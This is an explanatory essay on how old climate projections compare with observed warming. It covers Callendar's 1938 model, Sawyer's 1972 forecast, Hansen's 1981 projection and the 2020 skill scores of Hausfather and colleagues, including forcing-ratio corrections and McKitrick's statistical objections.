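Later work explained much of the gap between models and HadCRUT4. Cowtan and colleagues calculated that mixing air and water temperatures accounted for 27 per cent of it in 2009 to 2013. Another 27 per cent came from the models' assumptions about volcanoes, the sun and greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too strong. HadCRUT4 also left out much of the Arctic, which was warming fast. RealClimate reports that filling in the missing areas raises the trend for 1998 to 2012 from 0.05 to 0.12 °C per decade, the same as the long-term trend.

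Jones is less convinced by filling in missing regions, since some of the methods smooth the data too much or cause problems in Antarctica. He correctly points out that HadCRUT4 warmed about as fast as the other records from 1979 to 2014. But that doesn't show the gaps had little effect from 1998 to 2012, because missing regions can distort a 15-year trend much more than a 36-year one.

AIP attributes the slowdown mainly to the oceans, where strong trade winds brought cold water to the surface of the eastern Pacific. The slowdown ended in 2015 with another strong El Niño.

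### How many years a test needs

The IPCC's two ranges give a rule of thumb. Over 15 years the trend was uncertain by about 0.10 °C per decade either way, and over 62 years by about 0.03. The margin therefore shrinks almost in proportion to the length of the period:

margin in °C per decade ≈ 1.5 ÷ number of years

This gives 0.10 for 15 years and 0.024 for 62, which is slightly too optimistic. Turning it round gives the number of years that a test needs:

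years needed ≈ 1.5 ÷ difference to detect, in °C per decade

The table applies this to a projection of 0.20 °C per decade.

| Actual warming, °C per decade | Difference | Years needed to notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | About 11 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 15 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 30 |
| 0.186 (the air and sea mismatch) | 0.014 | More than 100 |

The formula gives 7.5 years for the first row, but a single El Niño can dominate a period that short. The 11-year figure comes from Michaels and colleagues, who found that the chance of a zero or negative trend in the models falls below 5 per cent at about that length.

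A comparison over 15 years can show that a projection is twice as high as it should be, but showing that one is a third too high takes about 30 years. The 1970 forecasts for the year 2000 cover 30 years, which is just long enough. The IPCC's 2007 projection, which Hausfather and colleagues left out as too recent, reached 15 years in 2022 and will reach 30 in 2037.

The rule allows only for natural ups and downs. By this rule, warming of 0.05 °C per decade from carbon dioxide should have become noticeable after about 30 years in the middle of the century. It didn't, because haze was also increasing. Comparing over a longer period doesn't remove an influence that the forecaster left out. The rule also assumes that the tester didn't pick the starting year to suit the answer. Hausfather and colleagues avoided this problem by starting every comparison in the year the prediction was published.

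### Naik's test of 2014

During the slowdown, Vipul Naik, writing as a non-expert, set out in advance how future warming would change his view in *Carbon dioxide, climate sensitivity, feedbacks, and the historical record* (2014). He found both the sceptics' estimates of 1.3 to 2 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide and the IPCC's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C plausible, and expected the next 10 to 15 years to help decide between them. He would lean towards the sceptics if warming stayed as slow as it had been for the previous 15 years, and towards a medium or high sensitivity if it returned to the rate of 1978 to 1998. He admitted that he didn't know the numbers well enough to make the test more exact.

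The slow rate was about 0.05 °C per decade, and the trend of about 0.16 °C per decade from 1979 to 2014 can represent the faster one. By the rule above, a difference of 0.11 °C per decade takes about 14 years to detect, so Naik chose a sensible length of time.

Twelve years have now passed. According to the IPCC's 2021 assessment, the Earth was on average 1.09 °C warmer in 2011–2020 than in 1850–1900. In 2016–2025 it was 1.26 °C warmer. The midpoints of those decades are five years apart, so the Earth warmed at about 0.34 °C per decade. This is twice the faster of Naik's two rates, and it is far above the slower one even with a margin of 0.15 or a little more for so short a period. By his own test, he should lean towards a medium or high sensitivity.

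The result is stronger evidence about the slowdown than about sensitivity. An El Niño helped make 2024 very warm, and human-caused warming is rising at 0.27 °C per decade, more slowly than the observed figure. Part of that rise is due to cleaner air, since aerosols now offset less of the warming from greenhouse gases. A climate of modest sensitivity could warm quickly for a while if the forcing grew quickly, and Naik's test cannot account for that.

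## Correcting for a wrong scenario

When a projection assumed the wrong scenario, researchers can judge its climate model separately from the scenario in two ways. They can rerun the model with the actual greenhouse gas concentrations, if they have its equations or a good copy of them. They can also divide the projected warming by the projected forcing and compare the result with the same ratio for the real Earth, which requires only published figures.

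### Callendar's forecast for 2000

Guy Callendar's 1938 model is simple enough to rerun on a pocket calculator. Like Arrhenius, he assumed that the Earth had fully adjusted to each level of carbon dioxide. According to Anderson and colleagues, he improved on Arrhenius by replacing Langley's moonlight readings with absorption measurements that Heinrich Rubens and Emil Aschkinass published in 1898, and by dividing the air into layers, each with its own temperature, water vapour and carbon dioxide. He calculated how much more infrared the sky would send down as carbon dioxide rose and how much this would warm the ground, then drew a single curve of warming against carbon dioxide.

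Historians disagree about how Callendar's model treated water vapour. Anderson and colleagues write that he let it increase with warming. Archer and Pierrehumbert, in *The Sky is Rising!*, write that he held the air's temperature fixed and ignored this feedback. Archer and Pierrehumbert are probably right, since Callendar's curve gives nearly the same warming as Möller's later calculation with a fixed amount of vapour. Callendar also thought that clouds would counteract any change in vapour by reflecting more sunlight.

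At the time, meteorologists doubted both the radiation calculation and the link to measured warming. Physics World quotes Sir George Simpson, a leading meteorologist, calling the link "rather a coincidence".

To forecast warming, Callendar had to estimate future carbon dioxide levels. He estimated that people had added about 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the previous half century and that three-quarters of it was still in the air, when the true share was about half. He also assumed that emissions would stay constant. He forecast 0.16 °C of warming by the end of the twentieth century, but the Earth warmed by about 0.6 °C. *The Callendar effect* (World Economic Forum, 2022) gives his figure for the twenty-first century as 0.39 °C, which the Earth had passed before that century began.

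### Rerunning the model with the gases that came

Anderson and colleagues fitted a formula to Callendar's curve for concentrations between 220 and 600 ppm:

warming = 2.28 × ln(C/100) − 2.50

C is the concentration in ppm, and the warming is in °C. Callendar drew the zero line of his graph at 296 ppm. The formula gives −0.03 °C there, which is close enough for a fitted curve. Each doubling of the concentration adds 2.28 × ln 2, or about 1.6 °C.

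| Carbon dioxide | What it represents | Warming from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 296 ppm | Callendar's zero line | −0.03 °C |
| 370 ppm | The level in 2000 | 0.48 °C |
| 426 ppm | The level in 2025 | 0.80 °C |
| 592 ppm | Twice 296 ppm | 1.55 °C |

Callendar expected a much smaller rise in carbon dioxide than occurred. By the same formula, his predicted warming of 0.16 °C corresponds to a rise of about 7 per cent, but the actual rise, from 296 to 370 ppm, was 25 per cent.

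Using carbon dioxide alone leaves out the effects of other gases and aerosols, which also changed. Anderson and colleagues therefore used the carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would by itself have the same effect as all of them together. The formula then gave 0.52 °C of warming over the twentieth century. Correcting the inputs reduced Callendar's error by about four-fifths, from 0.44 to 0.08 °C.

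Some of the remaining gap may come from the baseline. Anderson and colleagues measured warming from the average for 1880 to 1935, as Callendar had. Volcanic eruptions, which his model omits, cooled several of those years, making the later warming look larger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the whole century might be a more representative baseline. The rerun also omits the sun's slight brightening around the middle of the century and the cooling from later eruptions.

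Stephen McIntyre, a prominent critic of mainstream climate research, had already done a similar rerun in Climate Audit's *Guy Callendar vs the GCMs* (2013). He read 13 points off Callendar's curve and got 1.67 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. He then fed in a standard estimate of all the forcings and compared the result with 12 modern climate models for 1940 to 2013. None of the models matched the measured temperatures better than Callendar's curve, and ten did much worse. McIntyre thought this suggested that the modern models were too sensitive.

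His comparison ended during the slowdown after 1998, when the models looked too warm partly because of their assumed forcing, but Callendar's curve has continued to match the warming well since then. A response of 1.6 °C per doubling, applied to the 2025 forcing of 3.10 watts per square metre, gives about 1.3 °C of warming. In their 2026 update, Forster and colleagues estimate human-caused warming at 1.37 °C.

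But that result depends heavily on the estimate of aerosol cooling. When McIntyre left aerosols out, the curve gave far too much warming. In the 2026 update, the estimated offset from aerosols ranges from 0.40 to 1.58 watts per square metre. Putting those limits into the same calculation gives warming of 1.1 to 1.6 °C. Rerunning an old model with the observed gases therefore gives a range of answers, and whoever does it could pick an aerosol estimate that makes the model look good.

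### Two mistakes that cancelled

Callendar's curve gives the warming after the climate has fully adjusted, so his 1.6 °C is an equilibrium climate sensitivity, about half the IPCC's best estimate. The rerun still comes close to the observed warming because it also leaves out the delay caused by ocean heat uptake. Omitting this delay largely offsets the low sensitivity. His 1.6 °C happens to be close to the IPCC's transient climate response of 1.8 °C.

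If only 60 per cent of the warming had occurred so far, as in the IPCC's estimates, the rerun would have given about 0.31 °C instead of 0.52 °C. That figure is slightly too low for Callendar's less sensitive climate, which would adjust faster, but the result would still be well below 0.6 °C. A reader of Climate Audit made this objection in 2013. McIntyre replied that the curve outperformed the models however one interpreted it, but he accepted that the sensitivity inferred from it depends on the delay in warming.

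Hawkins and Jones note that Callendar also balanced heat at the ground rather than at the top of the atmosphere. Plass and Möller did the same, and their answers depended heavily on their assumptions. The rerun shows that Callendar's curve had about the right slope for the twentieth century, but a flawed method can produce the right slope by luck. Anderson and colleagues are therefore too generous when they argue that his model captured the core physics of warming, and that modern models add further feedbacks to it.

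The two mistakes should stop cancelling if the gases stop building up, because the ocean would keep warming for decades while warming on Callendar's curve would end at once. Anderson and colleagues used the curve to project warming to 2100 under two scenarios and compared the results with modern models. Under high emissions it gave 2.8 °C, about three-quarters of the models' 3.7 °C. Under the lowest emissions it gave 0.4 °C, less than half of the models' 1.0 °C. They attribute the shortfalls to missing feedbacks but acknowledge that the curve wrongly assumes the Earth is in equilibrium. Leaving out the ocean's delay would explain why the curve does worse in the low scenario.

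### Dividing the warming by the forcing

For most old models nobody has a convenient curve to rerun. Hausfather and colleagues used the implied transient response instead:

implied transient response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing

Multiplying the ratio of warming to forcing by 3.7 watts per square metre scales it to a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, a modeller might expect forcing to rise by 1.5 watts per square metre and the Earth to warm by 0.75 °C, when forcing actually rises by 1.0 and the Earth warms by 0.50 °C. The forecast warming is 50% too high, but both ratios scale to 1.85 °C, so the model's response to forcing is right and the error comes from its scenario.

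For the real Earth, the 2026 figures give 3.7 × 1.37 ÷ 3.10, or about 1.6 °C. This is slightly too low, because the forcing figure covers a longer period than the warming figure.

Hausfather and colleagues plotted temperature against forcing for the years of each projection, fitted a straight line and multiplied its slope by 3.7. They did the same for the observations, combining five temperature records with 1,000 possible histories of forcing to allow for uncertainty in both.

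The ratio is useful only if warming is roughly proportional to forcing. The energy equation from the first section, N = F + αT, shows when to expect this. Suppose that the ocean takes up κ watts per square metre for each degree that the surface has warmed, so that N = κT. Then:

κT = F + αT, so T = F ÷ (κ − α)

With α at −1.31 and κ at about 0.87, the denominator is 2.18, and a forcing of 3.93 gives 1.8 °C of warming. The equation does not include how fast forcing rises, so two scenarios run through the same model should give the same ratio of warming to forcing, as long as forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean has hardly warmed. Hausfather and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the twentieth century met these conditions.

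Several projections matched observations better when judged by this ratio. The economist William Nordhaus in 1977 and Schneider and Thompson in 1981 projected more warming than occurred, but their implied responses agreed with observations. One of Hansen's 1981 scenarios projected too little warming, but its implied response also agreed.

Other projections looked worse after this correction. In the 1970s, Manabe, Mitchell, Benton and Broecker all forecast roughly the right temperatures, but the warming they implied for a given forcing was at the high end of the observed range, and Mitchell's was outside it. Like Callendar, they assumed the climate adjusts instantly, which produced too much warming for a given forcing. They also counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small.

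The size of the first error can be estimated from their sensitivities of 2.3 or 2.4 °C. Without an ocean delay, these act as transient responses, and they are about 30 per cent above the IPCC's 1.8 °C, or 40 to 50 per cent above the 1.6 °C calculated from the 2026 figures.

### When the ratio misleads

A volcanic eruption changes the forcing much faster than the temperature can follow. If an eruption cut the forcing by 3 watts per square metre for a year and the Earth cooled by 0.4 °C, the ratio of temperature change to forcing would be equivalent to 0.5 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide, far below credible estimates. For this reason Hausfather and colleagues left volcanoes and the sun out of the forcing, but both still affected the measured temperatures.

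Fast growth in human-caused forcing has a similar but smaller effect. The temperature lags further behind the forcing, so the ratio of warming to forcing is too low. In most of the projections, forcing grew no more than 1.3 times as fast as observed, so this error was probably small.

The ratio can be much too high when forcing levels off. The Earth keeps warming because of gases that people added earlier, so the warming is divided by a very small change in forcing. The table shows this for an invented climate with a transient response of 1.8 °C, in which earlier gases cause another 0.10 °C of warming during the projection.

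| New forcing, watts per square metre | Warming from new forcing | Warming left over from earlier | Implied transient response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.97 °C | 0.10 °C | 2.0 °C |
| 1.0 | 0.49 °C | 0.10 °C | 2.2 °C |
| 0.25 | 0.12 °C | 0.10 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 0 | 0 °C | 0.10 °C | Impossible to calculate |

In one of Hansen's three 1988 scenarios, forcing was nearly constant after 2000. That scenario's implied warming per unit of forcing was too high, although the same model's results for the other two scenarios were consistent with observations.

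### McKitrick's objection

In 2018 the independent researcher Nic Lewis and the climate scientist Judith Curry used measured warming and forcing to estimate a transient response of about 1.3 °C, lower than most climate models give. If models are too sensitive, it seems odd that Hausfather and colleagues found most old projections agreed with observations. The economist Ross McKitrick offered an explanation on Curry's blog in January 2020.

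McKitrick argued that Hausfather and colleagues had used the wrong kind of regression to fit the line. Human-caused forcing drifts upward without returning to a fixed path, which makes it non-stationary. By his tests, temperature does return to its trend line after each warm or cold spell. If so, temperature can't be a simple multiple of forcing, and fitting one to the other can give a result that looks far more precise than it is.

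A common remedy is to compare year-to-year changes in temperature with those in forcing. McKitrick did this for the later models. His ranges for the observed response were so wide that they included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. They also included Lewis and Curry's estimate, so he concluded that the conflict had disappeared.

McKitrick is right that 20 or 30 years of data can't determine the response precisely, and that agreement between two very uncertain numbers means little. But his remedy would give wide ranges even if the true response were exactly 1.8 °C. The information about the response is in the slow rise, which the method removes, leaving yearly changes that are mostly noise. People are now warming the Earth by about 0.027 °C a year, or 0.05 °C in two years, while internal variability alone raised the temperature by about 0.2 °C between 2022 and 2024. McKitrick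 concedes that the method "wipes out a lot of information in the data".

The same noise weakens his case that temperature can't follow forcing. Over a few decades, a steadily rising forcing looks much like a straight line, and large yearly swings in temperature can hide small departures from that line. A statistical test on so short a record can easily miss the connection that the energy equation predicts.

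The figure of 1.6 °C above comes from dividing the total warming by the total forcing, so a fault in fitting a line to yearly data can't explain it, although Forster and colleagues did use statistical methods to separate the human-caused part of the warming. If aerosols had offset only 0.40 watts per square metre, the same division would give 1.4 °C, which is close to Lewis and Curry's value. If they had offset 1.58, it would give 2.0 °C. Different estimates of forcing can therefore account for most of the disagreement without invoking the choice of regression.

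McKitrick's argument about natural events is stronger. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the early part of any record that starts in 1988, which makes the later warming look steeper. When he removed the estimated effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed trend for 1988 to 2017 fell from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. If the forcing is unchanged, the observed warming per unit of forcing also falls by a quarter. The adjustment therefore matters for projections published just before the eruption. It made no difference to the trend for 1995 to 2017, and it raised the trend for 2001 to 2017 slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18 °C per decade.

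He also suggested that old models were right for the wrong reason. A natural cycle may have added to the warming between the late 1970s and 2008. If so, a model that attributed all of that warming to carbon dioxide would have needed too high a sensitivity. Warming slowed for some years after 1998, which fits this idea. But it has since become faster than before the slowdown, which is hard to explain if a natural cycle caused much of the earlier warming.

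Nic Lewis, commenting on the models of the 1970s, calculated that total forcing had grown more than 50 per cent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. A model that counted only carbon dioxide and matched both the warming and the carbon dioxide must therefore have had a response more than 50 per cent too high. The rough calculation from the models' sensitivities gave an excess of 30 to 50 per cent, and Hausfather and colleagues also describe the responses as high, so Lewis is broadly right.

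### Scoring the warming itself

Some climate scientists would avoid the ratio altogether. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of standard tests for climate models, but leaves out the transient response because it is a theoretical quantity that nobody can observe directly. The real atmosphere will never go through exactly 70 years in which carbon dioxide grows by 1 per cent a year and nothing else changes.

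They compare realised warming, the average temperature since 2015 relative to 1985–2014. They use this average instead of the trend since 2015 because internal variability dominates a trend over a single decade. Models must also use updated estimates of emissions, so the test is in effect a rerun of the models with the emissions that occurred.

This test compares models with only one global figure, so a worse model may come closer to it by luck. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore use the figure to flag models that don't fit the observed warming, but leave it out of their rankings.

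They also show that temperatures since 2015 help separate the effects of climate sensitivity and aerosol cooling. Before then, a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling and a less sensitive one with weak cooling could produce much the same temperatures. In an idealised experiment, they treated the output of one climate model as the real world and tried to work out its sensitivity and aerosol cooling from its temperatures. With data to 2014, the warming they inferred for 2050 was uncertain by almost a degree. Adding 2015 to 2025 cut the variance, a measure of the spread, by about half. Doing the same for the real world will be harder, since the experiment used a single model and simplified uncertainties.

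Wrong inputs can also distort the realised warming test. The current forcing data leave out the 2020 limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, which reduced aerosol cooling, and the water vapour that an undersea volcano near Tonga added to the stratosphere in 2022. Watson-Parris and colleagues warn that these missing effects could appear in the test as model error. They expect newer data to include both.

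### Does this excuse a failed forecast?

Hausfather and colleagues defend correcting a forecast's inputs after it has failed, though the practice can seem too convenient. They point out that climate modellers can't be expected to foresee emissions, which depend on population, technology and economic growth. For the same reason, Callendar's physics shouldn't be judged by his guess about coal.

The correction can also make a forecast look worse. Mitchell's 1970 forecast was one of the best of its decade when judged by temperature alone, but the ratio showed that its response was too strong. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection was too low by either measure.

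How accurate a forecast looks depends on which inputs we correct. Callendar wrongly assumed that emissions would stay constant, which was a guess about society, and that three-quarters of the carbon dioxide emitted stays in the air, which was a claim about nature. Rerunning his model with measured concentrations corrects both errors. If we correct only the emissions, the concentration in 2000 comes out at about 407 ppm instead of the measured 370, and his formula gives 0.70 °C of warming from carbon dioxide alone. His forecast was too low by 0.44 °C as published. It is too low by about 0.1 °C with measured concentrations and too high by about 0.1 °C with only the emissions corrected.

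Correcting the scenario afterwards would not have helped someone in 1938 who wanted to know how warm the Earth would be in 2000. The predicted warming was too low by almost a factor of four. Anyone planning a harbour or a reservoir depends on the emissions forecast as much as on the physics, so the uncorrected comparison is the right one for them.

McKitrick similarly argues that the IPCC's scenarios since the 1990s have exaggerated future carbon dioxide, and that many authors treat the highest of them as what will happen if governments do nothing. Even if a model responds correctly to such a scenario, its projection can give readers the wrong idea of the future. Modellers can offer several scenarios instead of forecasting emissions, but readers still need to know how likely each one is.

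## Scoring the predictions

The old projections cover periods of different lengths, with different amounts of warming, so an error of 0.1 °C may be small for one and large for another. Comparing them requires a common scale. Hausfather and colleagues used a skill score to measure how large each projection's error was, and a consistency test to check whether the error was too large to be due to chance.

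### The skill score

Forecasters distinguish a forecast's accuracy, which is how close it came to what happened, from its skill. Skill, as the Australian research centre CAWCR defines it, is accuracy relative to a reference forecast, usually a naive one such as a random guess or "no change". Someone who forecasts a dry day every day in a desert is very accurate but has no skill.

For warming, the reference in the 2020 study is a forecast of no change at all. Hausfather and colleagues took this method from Hargreaves (2010), in *Skill and uncertainty in climate models*, who had found that one early model forecast did have skill. For a trend, the score is

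skill score = 1 − (size of the error ÷ observed trend)

If a model projected warming of 0.15 °C per decade and the Earth warmed by 0.18, the error is 0.03, or one sixth of the observed trend. The score is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. A prediction of no change would score 0, and a projection that did worse than that would have a negative score.

The study itself uses the root-mean-square error, a kind of average of the errors over all the years. This gives the same result if both trends are straight lines from the same starting point. After 10 years the projection is 0.03 °C too low and the no-change forecast is 0.18 °C too low. After 30 years the errors are 0.09 and 0.54 °C, so the ratio is still one-sixth.

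The score penalizes overestimates of warming more than underestimates by the same factor. A projection of half the observed warming scores 0.5, but a projection of twice the observed warming scores 0, the same as predicting no change. An underestimate can score below 0 only if it projects cooling, while scores for overestimates have no lower limit.

### The consistency test

The second measure uses the difference between the projected and observed trends. Natural ups and downs make the observed trend uncertain, and some projections have their own range, so the difference has a range too. Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent range of the difference includes zero.

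Two invented projections show that this isn't the same as being accurate. The margins come from the earlier rule of thumb, 1.5 divided by the number of years.

| | Projection A | Projection B |
|---|---|---|
| Years compared | 37 | 15 |
| Projected trend, °C per decade | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Observed trend, °C per decade | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Difference | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Margin either way | 0.04 | 0.10 |
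| Range of the difference | −0.09 to −0.01 | −0.01 to +0.19 |
| Consistent? | No | Yes |
| Skill score | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Projection A is closer to the truth than Projection B, but it fails because 37 years of data are enough to show that it was too low. Projection B passes because 15 years of data are too few to rule it out.

The 2020 study also found that one of Hansen's 1981 scenarios scored 0.77 but was inconsistent with the observed warming, while the projection in the IPCC's 1990 report scored 0.63 and was consistent, partly because it covered nine fewer years. "Consistent" therefore means only that the observations don't contradict a projection, which is weaker evidence of accuracy when the record is shorter.

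### The results of the 2020 study

Hausfather and colleagues evaluated each projection from its publication to the end of 2017, or to its last year if that came sooner. Five of the projections from the early 1970s ended in 2000, and Broecker's ended in 2010.

Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming over time, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little. When the comparison used warming per unit of forcing, 14 were consistent with observations. This comparison matters most for the eight projections whose forcing grew significantly faster or slower than estimates of the actual forcing.

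The table gives the scores for the twentieth-century projections, with their uncertainty ranges in brackets. It leaves out the projection from the IPCC's 2001 report, which scored 0.81 (0.15 to 0.98) on warming over time and 0.76 (−0.13 to 0.98) on warming per unit of forcing, and was consistent with observations on both measures.

| Projection | Years compared | Score for warming over time | Consistent? | Score for warming per unit of forcing | Consistent? |
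|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 (0.57 to 0.99) | Yes | 0.51 (−0.11 to 0.94) | Yes |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 (0.69 to 0.99) | Yes | 0.41 (−0.26 to 0.90) | Too high |
| Benton, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.78 (0.45 to 0.97) | Yes | 0.63 (0.06 to 0.96) | Yes |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 (0.16 to 0.25) | Too low | 0.42 (0.28 to 0.59) | Too low |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 (0.49 to 0.99) | Yes | 0.83 (0.43 to 0.98) | Yes |
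| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 (0.64 to 0.98) | Yes | 0.72 (0.31 to 0.97) | Yes |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.84) | Too high | 0.79 (0.48 to 0.98) | Yes |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 (0.53 to 0.94) | Too high | 0.82 (0.52 to 0.98) | Yes |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 (0.81 to 0.99) | Yes | 0.74 (0.59 to 0.93) | Yes |
| Hansen, 1981, scenario 2a | 1981–2017 | 0.77 (0.66 to 0.91) | Too low | 0.87 (0.69 to 0.99) | Yes |
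| Hansen, 1988, scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 (0.01 to 0.68) | Too high | 0.81 (0.63 to 0.98) | Yes |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 (0.08 to 0.77) | Too high | 0.79 (0.41 to 0.98) | Yes |
| Hansen, 1988, scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 (0.48 to 0.89) | Too low | 0.28 (−0.46 to 0.84) | Too high |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 (0.29 to 0.87) | Yes | 0.86 (0.68 to 0.99) | Yes |
| Manabe and Stouffer, 1993 | 1993–2017 | 0.71 (0.20 to 0.97) | Yes | 0.87 (0.61 to 0.99) | Yes |
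| IPCC, 1995 | 1995–2017 | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.95) | Yes | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.91) | Yes |

Hausfather and colleagues report an average score of 0.69 on both measures. (They seem to have included the IPCC's 2007 projection in these averages. Without it, the 17 scores for warming over time average 0.70.)

Correcting for the scenario changed seven of the 17 scores by more than 0.2, but the average stayed the same because the gains and losses happened to balance. Mitchell's score fell from 0.91 to 0.41, and the score for Hansen's 1988 scenario A rose from 0.38 to 0.81.

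The overall averages also combine two groups that scored better on different measures. The six projections from 1970 to 1975 average 0.73 on warming over time but only 0.59 on warming per unit of forcing. The eleven later ones average 0.68 and 0.75. The early forecasters usually overestimated the response to forcing, while several of the later ones used forcing scenarios that were too high.

Rasool and Schneider's score of 0.19 also pulls the average down. The median of the 17 scores is 0.76 on both measures, which better represents a typical projection.

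### What the ranges mean

Some of the ranges are so wide that the scores hardly distinguish one projection from another. For warming per unit of forcing, the range for Manabe's 1970 projection runs from −0.11, slightly worse than assuming no change, to 0.94, which is almost perfect. Hansen's 1981 scenario 1 has the highest score for warming over time, at 0.93, but nine of the other 16 projections have ranges that reach 0.93 or more, so the table does not show that scenario 1 was the best projection.

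The ranges are usually wider for warming per unit of forcing, because scientists don't know exactly how much the forcing grew. Short periods also widen the ranges, so Hausfather and colleagues advise caution with the scores of the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 projections.

Rasool and Schneider's score has a narrow range, 0.16 to 0.25, mostly because of how it is calculated, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the evidence is strong. When a projection is too low, its score is the projected trend divided by the observed one. If the true trend were a fifth higher or lower than the best estimate, a score of 0.19 would change only to 0.16 or 0.24.

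Even a perfect projection would usually score a little below 1, because any error in the observed trend, in either direction, counts as an error in the projection.

The ranges also leave out some sources of error. The mismatch between air and sea temperatures makes the models' trends about 7 per cent too high, so a model with exactly the right trend would score about 0.93, the same score as Hansen's, instead of a perfect 1.

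Averaging 17 scores doesn't remove these uncertainties, because the projections overlap in time and the study compares them all with the same few temperature records. If those records understate the warming, correcting them would raise most of the scores for the high projections and lower those for the low ones. The average is therefore less certain than an average of 17 independent experiments.

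### Sawyer's forecast for 2000

John Sawyer was director of research at the Met Office, Britain's weather service. In *Man-made Carbon Dioxide and the “Greenhouse” Effect* (1972), published in *Nature*, he reviewed what scientists knew about carbon dioxide and forecast how much the world would warm by the end of the century. Global temperatures had been falling slightly for about two decades, so extending the trend would have produced a forecast of more cooling.

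Sawyer forecast 0.6 °C of warming by 2000. Skeptical Science's *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* explains that he started with Manabe and Wetherald's figure of 2.4 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. He took a quarter of that figure because Bert Bolin had estimated that carbon dioxide would rise by 25 per cent by 2000.

Sawyer could have used the sensitivity in Rasool and Schneider's paper of the year before, which he also cited. Their estimate of 0.8 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide would have given him only 0.2 °C of warming.

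Betts (2022), in *The 50th anniversary of a remarkable global-warming prediction*, points out that Sawyer didn't define the 0.6 °C, because he named no period over which to average the temperatures. Betts compared the 20 years around 1972 with the 20 years around 2000 and found 0.48 °C of warming. The score can be worked out by hand:

1 − (0.60 − 0.48) ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

In 2007 the Australian climate scientist Neville Nicholls put the observed warming at about 0.5 °C, which gives a score of 0.80. The 2020 study gives 0.83. The three scores differ because each uses a different definition of the warming, but all are well inside the study's range of 0.49 to 0.99. Physics Today's *Sawyer predicted global warming rate in 1972* (2007) quotes Nicholls calling the prediction "perhaps the most remarkable long-range forecast ever made".

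Sawyer deserves the praise for forecasting that the cooling would turn into warming, and roughly how much warming there would be. His calculation is less impressive, because carbon dioxide rose by only 14 per cent between the paper's publication and the end of the century, a little more than half the rise he assumed.

Betts thinks the other influences Sawyer left out, mainly methane and similar gases on one side and aerosols on the other, roughly cancelled. That is doubtful, since Nic Lewis calculated that total forcing has grown more than 50 per cent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. The actual 14 per cent rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 added about 0.7 watts per square metre, so if Lewis's ratio held up to then, all human influences together added about 1.05. The 25 per cent rise Sawyer predicted would have added 1.19, which is only slightly too strong because his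 overestimate of carbon dioxide roughly made up for the gases he ignored. The 2020 study also puts his forcing within the range of the estimates.

He also seems to have taken a quarter of 2.4 °C for a 25 per cent rise in carbon dioxide, which treats warming as proportional to the rise. Each doubling has the same effect, so a 25 per cent rise counts as 0.32 of a doubling. Using that fraction would have given him 0.77 °C and lowered his score against the observed 0.48 °C to about 0.4.

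The shortcut probably explains why Sawyer predicted warming per unit of forcing so much more accurately than Manabe, although they used nearly the same sensitivity. Sawyer predicted 0.6 °C of warming for 0.32 of a doubling, or 1.9 °C per doubling, which is close to the IPCC's transient climate response of 1.8 °C. He knew that he had ignored the ocean's delay, and the shortcut happened to lower his answer by about as much as the delay would have. Gavin Schmidt calls Sawyer's model the most accurate of the early ones on both temperature and forcing, but describes this as "somewhat fortuitous".

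Sawyer had less confidence in his estimate of 0.6 °C than his later admirers do. He noted that the calculation left out changes in clouds, snow and ice, and he thought a sound estimate would need a model of the whole atmospheric circulation. He saw "no cause for alarm" in a warming of 0.6 °C, but added that changes of a fraction of a degree could matter a good deal to farmers.

### Hansen's projection of 1981

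James Hansen and six colleagues at NASA published their projection nine years after Sawyer's and included the delay in warming caused by the ocean. Their model was a single column of air above an ocean, with a sensitivity of 2.8 °C. The ocean's top 100 metres warmed quickly and passed heat slowly down to 1,000 metres. They first ran the model from 1880 with the measured rise in carbon dioxide and estimates of volcanic dust. These two influences accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the smoothed temperature record.

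They considered fast, slow and no growth in energy use, with several mixtures of fuel. They projected 3 to 4.5 °C of warming by the end of the twenty-first century with fast growth and about 2.5 °C with slow growth. They expected 373 ppm of carbon dioxide in 2000, and the measured figure was about 370.

Hausfather and colleagues scored two of the scenarios. Scenario 1 got 0.93 on warming over time, the highest score in the study, but 0.74 on warming per unit of forcing. Scenario 2a got 0.77 on warming over time. Scenario 1's forcing was outside the range of the estimates. It must have been too strong, because the same model warmed less under scenario 2a, whose forcing was within the range. Scenario 1 therefore got the top score because its forcing grew too fast, which offset a response that was somewhat too weak. Scenario 2a had better forcing and a better response per unit of forcing, but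 too little warming.

van Oldenborgh and Haarsma (2012), in *Evaluating a 1981 temperature projection*, had already made a simpler check. They work at the Dutch weather institute, KNMI, and came across the old paper by chance. They laid NASA's temperature record over Hansen's graph and found that the projection had underestimated the trend by about 30 per cent, which corresponds to a score of 0.70. They compared fewer years than the 2020 study and treated the scenarios as one, since the scenarios hardly differ before the late 1990s.

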